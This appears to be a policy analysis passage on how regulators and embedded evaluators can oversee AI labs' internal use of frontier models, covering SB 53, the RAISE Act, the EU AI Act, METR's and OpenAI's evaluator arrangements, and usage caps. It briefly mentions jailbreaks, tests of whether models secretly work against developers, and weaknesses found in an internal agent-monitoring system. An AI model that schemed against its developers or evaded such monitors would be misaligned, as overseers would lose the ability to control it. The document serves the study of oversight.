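Outsiders still need to check whether such refusals work. OpenAI said its final safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks it had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly test that final version. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

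### What the law requires inside a laboratory

If the casual-use argument is right, the most important gap is the lab's own use, which customer limits don't restrict. No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a lab to get a regulator's permission before its staff start using a new model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use most directly. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any internal-use risk assessment, normally every three months. A lab could therefore start using a model, release it and collect a month of revenue between two summaries.

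New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These reports help overseers respond to an accident, but they come too late to prevent the first one.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. The Act also covers AI systems that a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, according to a legal analysis cited in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). One of the Act's explanatory passages exempts models used only for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A lab's coding agents help it build products, so lawyers could argue over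 whether the exemption applies. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the Act requires when a lab runs a model internally.

### What embedded evaluators can see

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch how a model is used internally before launch, when customer limits don't yet exist.

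Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, is more independent. By mid-October, six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can publicly object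 to the removals.

The arrangement gives overseers much better evidence but little power. METR had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and imprecise questions, among other faults. METR could publish this judgement, but it couldn't make Anthropic slow its research.

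Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of experience. He thought METR's researchers would spend most of their time just keeping up with the internal documents.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, including during internal use. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's tests for six weeks, but it can't publish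 results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI restricts whom they can talk to, and none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence behind them.

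Even limited access can reveal serious problems. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Could limits be designed for oversight?

A cap on how fast total use of a new model can grow could give overseers more time. If use starts at a share *s* of full demand and can grow by a factor of *g* each week, it reaches full demand after ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) weeks. Starting at 10% and growing by 25% a week, use would reach full demand in just over ten weeks. If an evaluator found a fault, a regulator could hold use at its current level, which it can't do when use depends on the supply of chips.

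If demand is steady, the delay would leave customers with only 39% of the use they wanted in the first 11 weeks, a loss equivalent to almost seven weeks of full use. If the lab served its biggest customers first, smaller ones would bear most of that loss. A growth cap also does little against harms that need only a few successes. And unless the cap covers the lab's own use, the lab could use the idle chips for research and finish its next model sooner.

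Staging access by purpose slows dangerous uses and leaves most others alone. Anthropic adopted a version of this in October for people who work in computer security. Its Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply. The Red Team tier lets approved organisations test systems by attacking them with permission. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and covers systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Anthropic and the US government vet applicants for that tier together.

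A lab could open such tiers one at a time as the evidence improves. But checking applicants takes work, and the rules favour organisations that already have security staff and a business subscription. If one government does the vetting, it also influences who may test critical systems in other countries. The restrictions burden ordinary users too, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of them found Fable's safeguards too broad.

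Labs could also report how much computing power they use to run their own models internally, how many agents they run and what those agents are allowed to do. The most useful item might be the date staff first use a new model. If OpenAI had been required to report that date for Astra, overseers could have started responding at least 27 days before the launch.

A report like this would be a small burden compared with delaying a release, though it might reveal research plans to competitors if it leaked. The amounts would be harder to interpret than the date, since running a model is also part of training it. Overseers would also still need to see some of what the agents do, because a large number of agents doesn't mean they are doing anything dangerous.

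Ansari examines a broader set of rules for the inference stage. He argues that governments still regulate mainly by training compute, although labs now also improve their models with inference compute. He classifies 20 mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what a company claims to run, and enforcing limits. He also discusses requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities and keep records, as banks do. He found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms use technology already in commercial service.

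That makes the proposals more practical than they may sound, but commercial technology may not be reliable enough for a regulator. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, giving five the same score and being more cautious about the other two. Ansari also found that the mechanisms work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't too capable. None was adequate against a powerful state running its own model.

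Internal use is a difficult case for these rules. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the company that runs it, the people who use it and anyone who modifies it. Inside a lab, one company fills all four roles, so a regulator can't rely on one party to check another. The regulator could ask the lab's cloud supplier for records, but Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's chips and also sell Claude, which gives them a reason not to examine its use thoroughly.

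Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. Anyone with enough chips could avoid request monitoring by running an open model privately.
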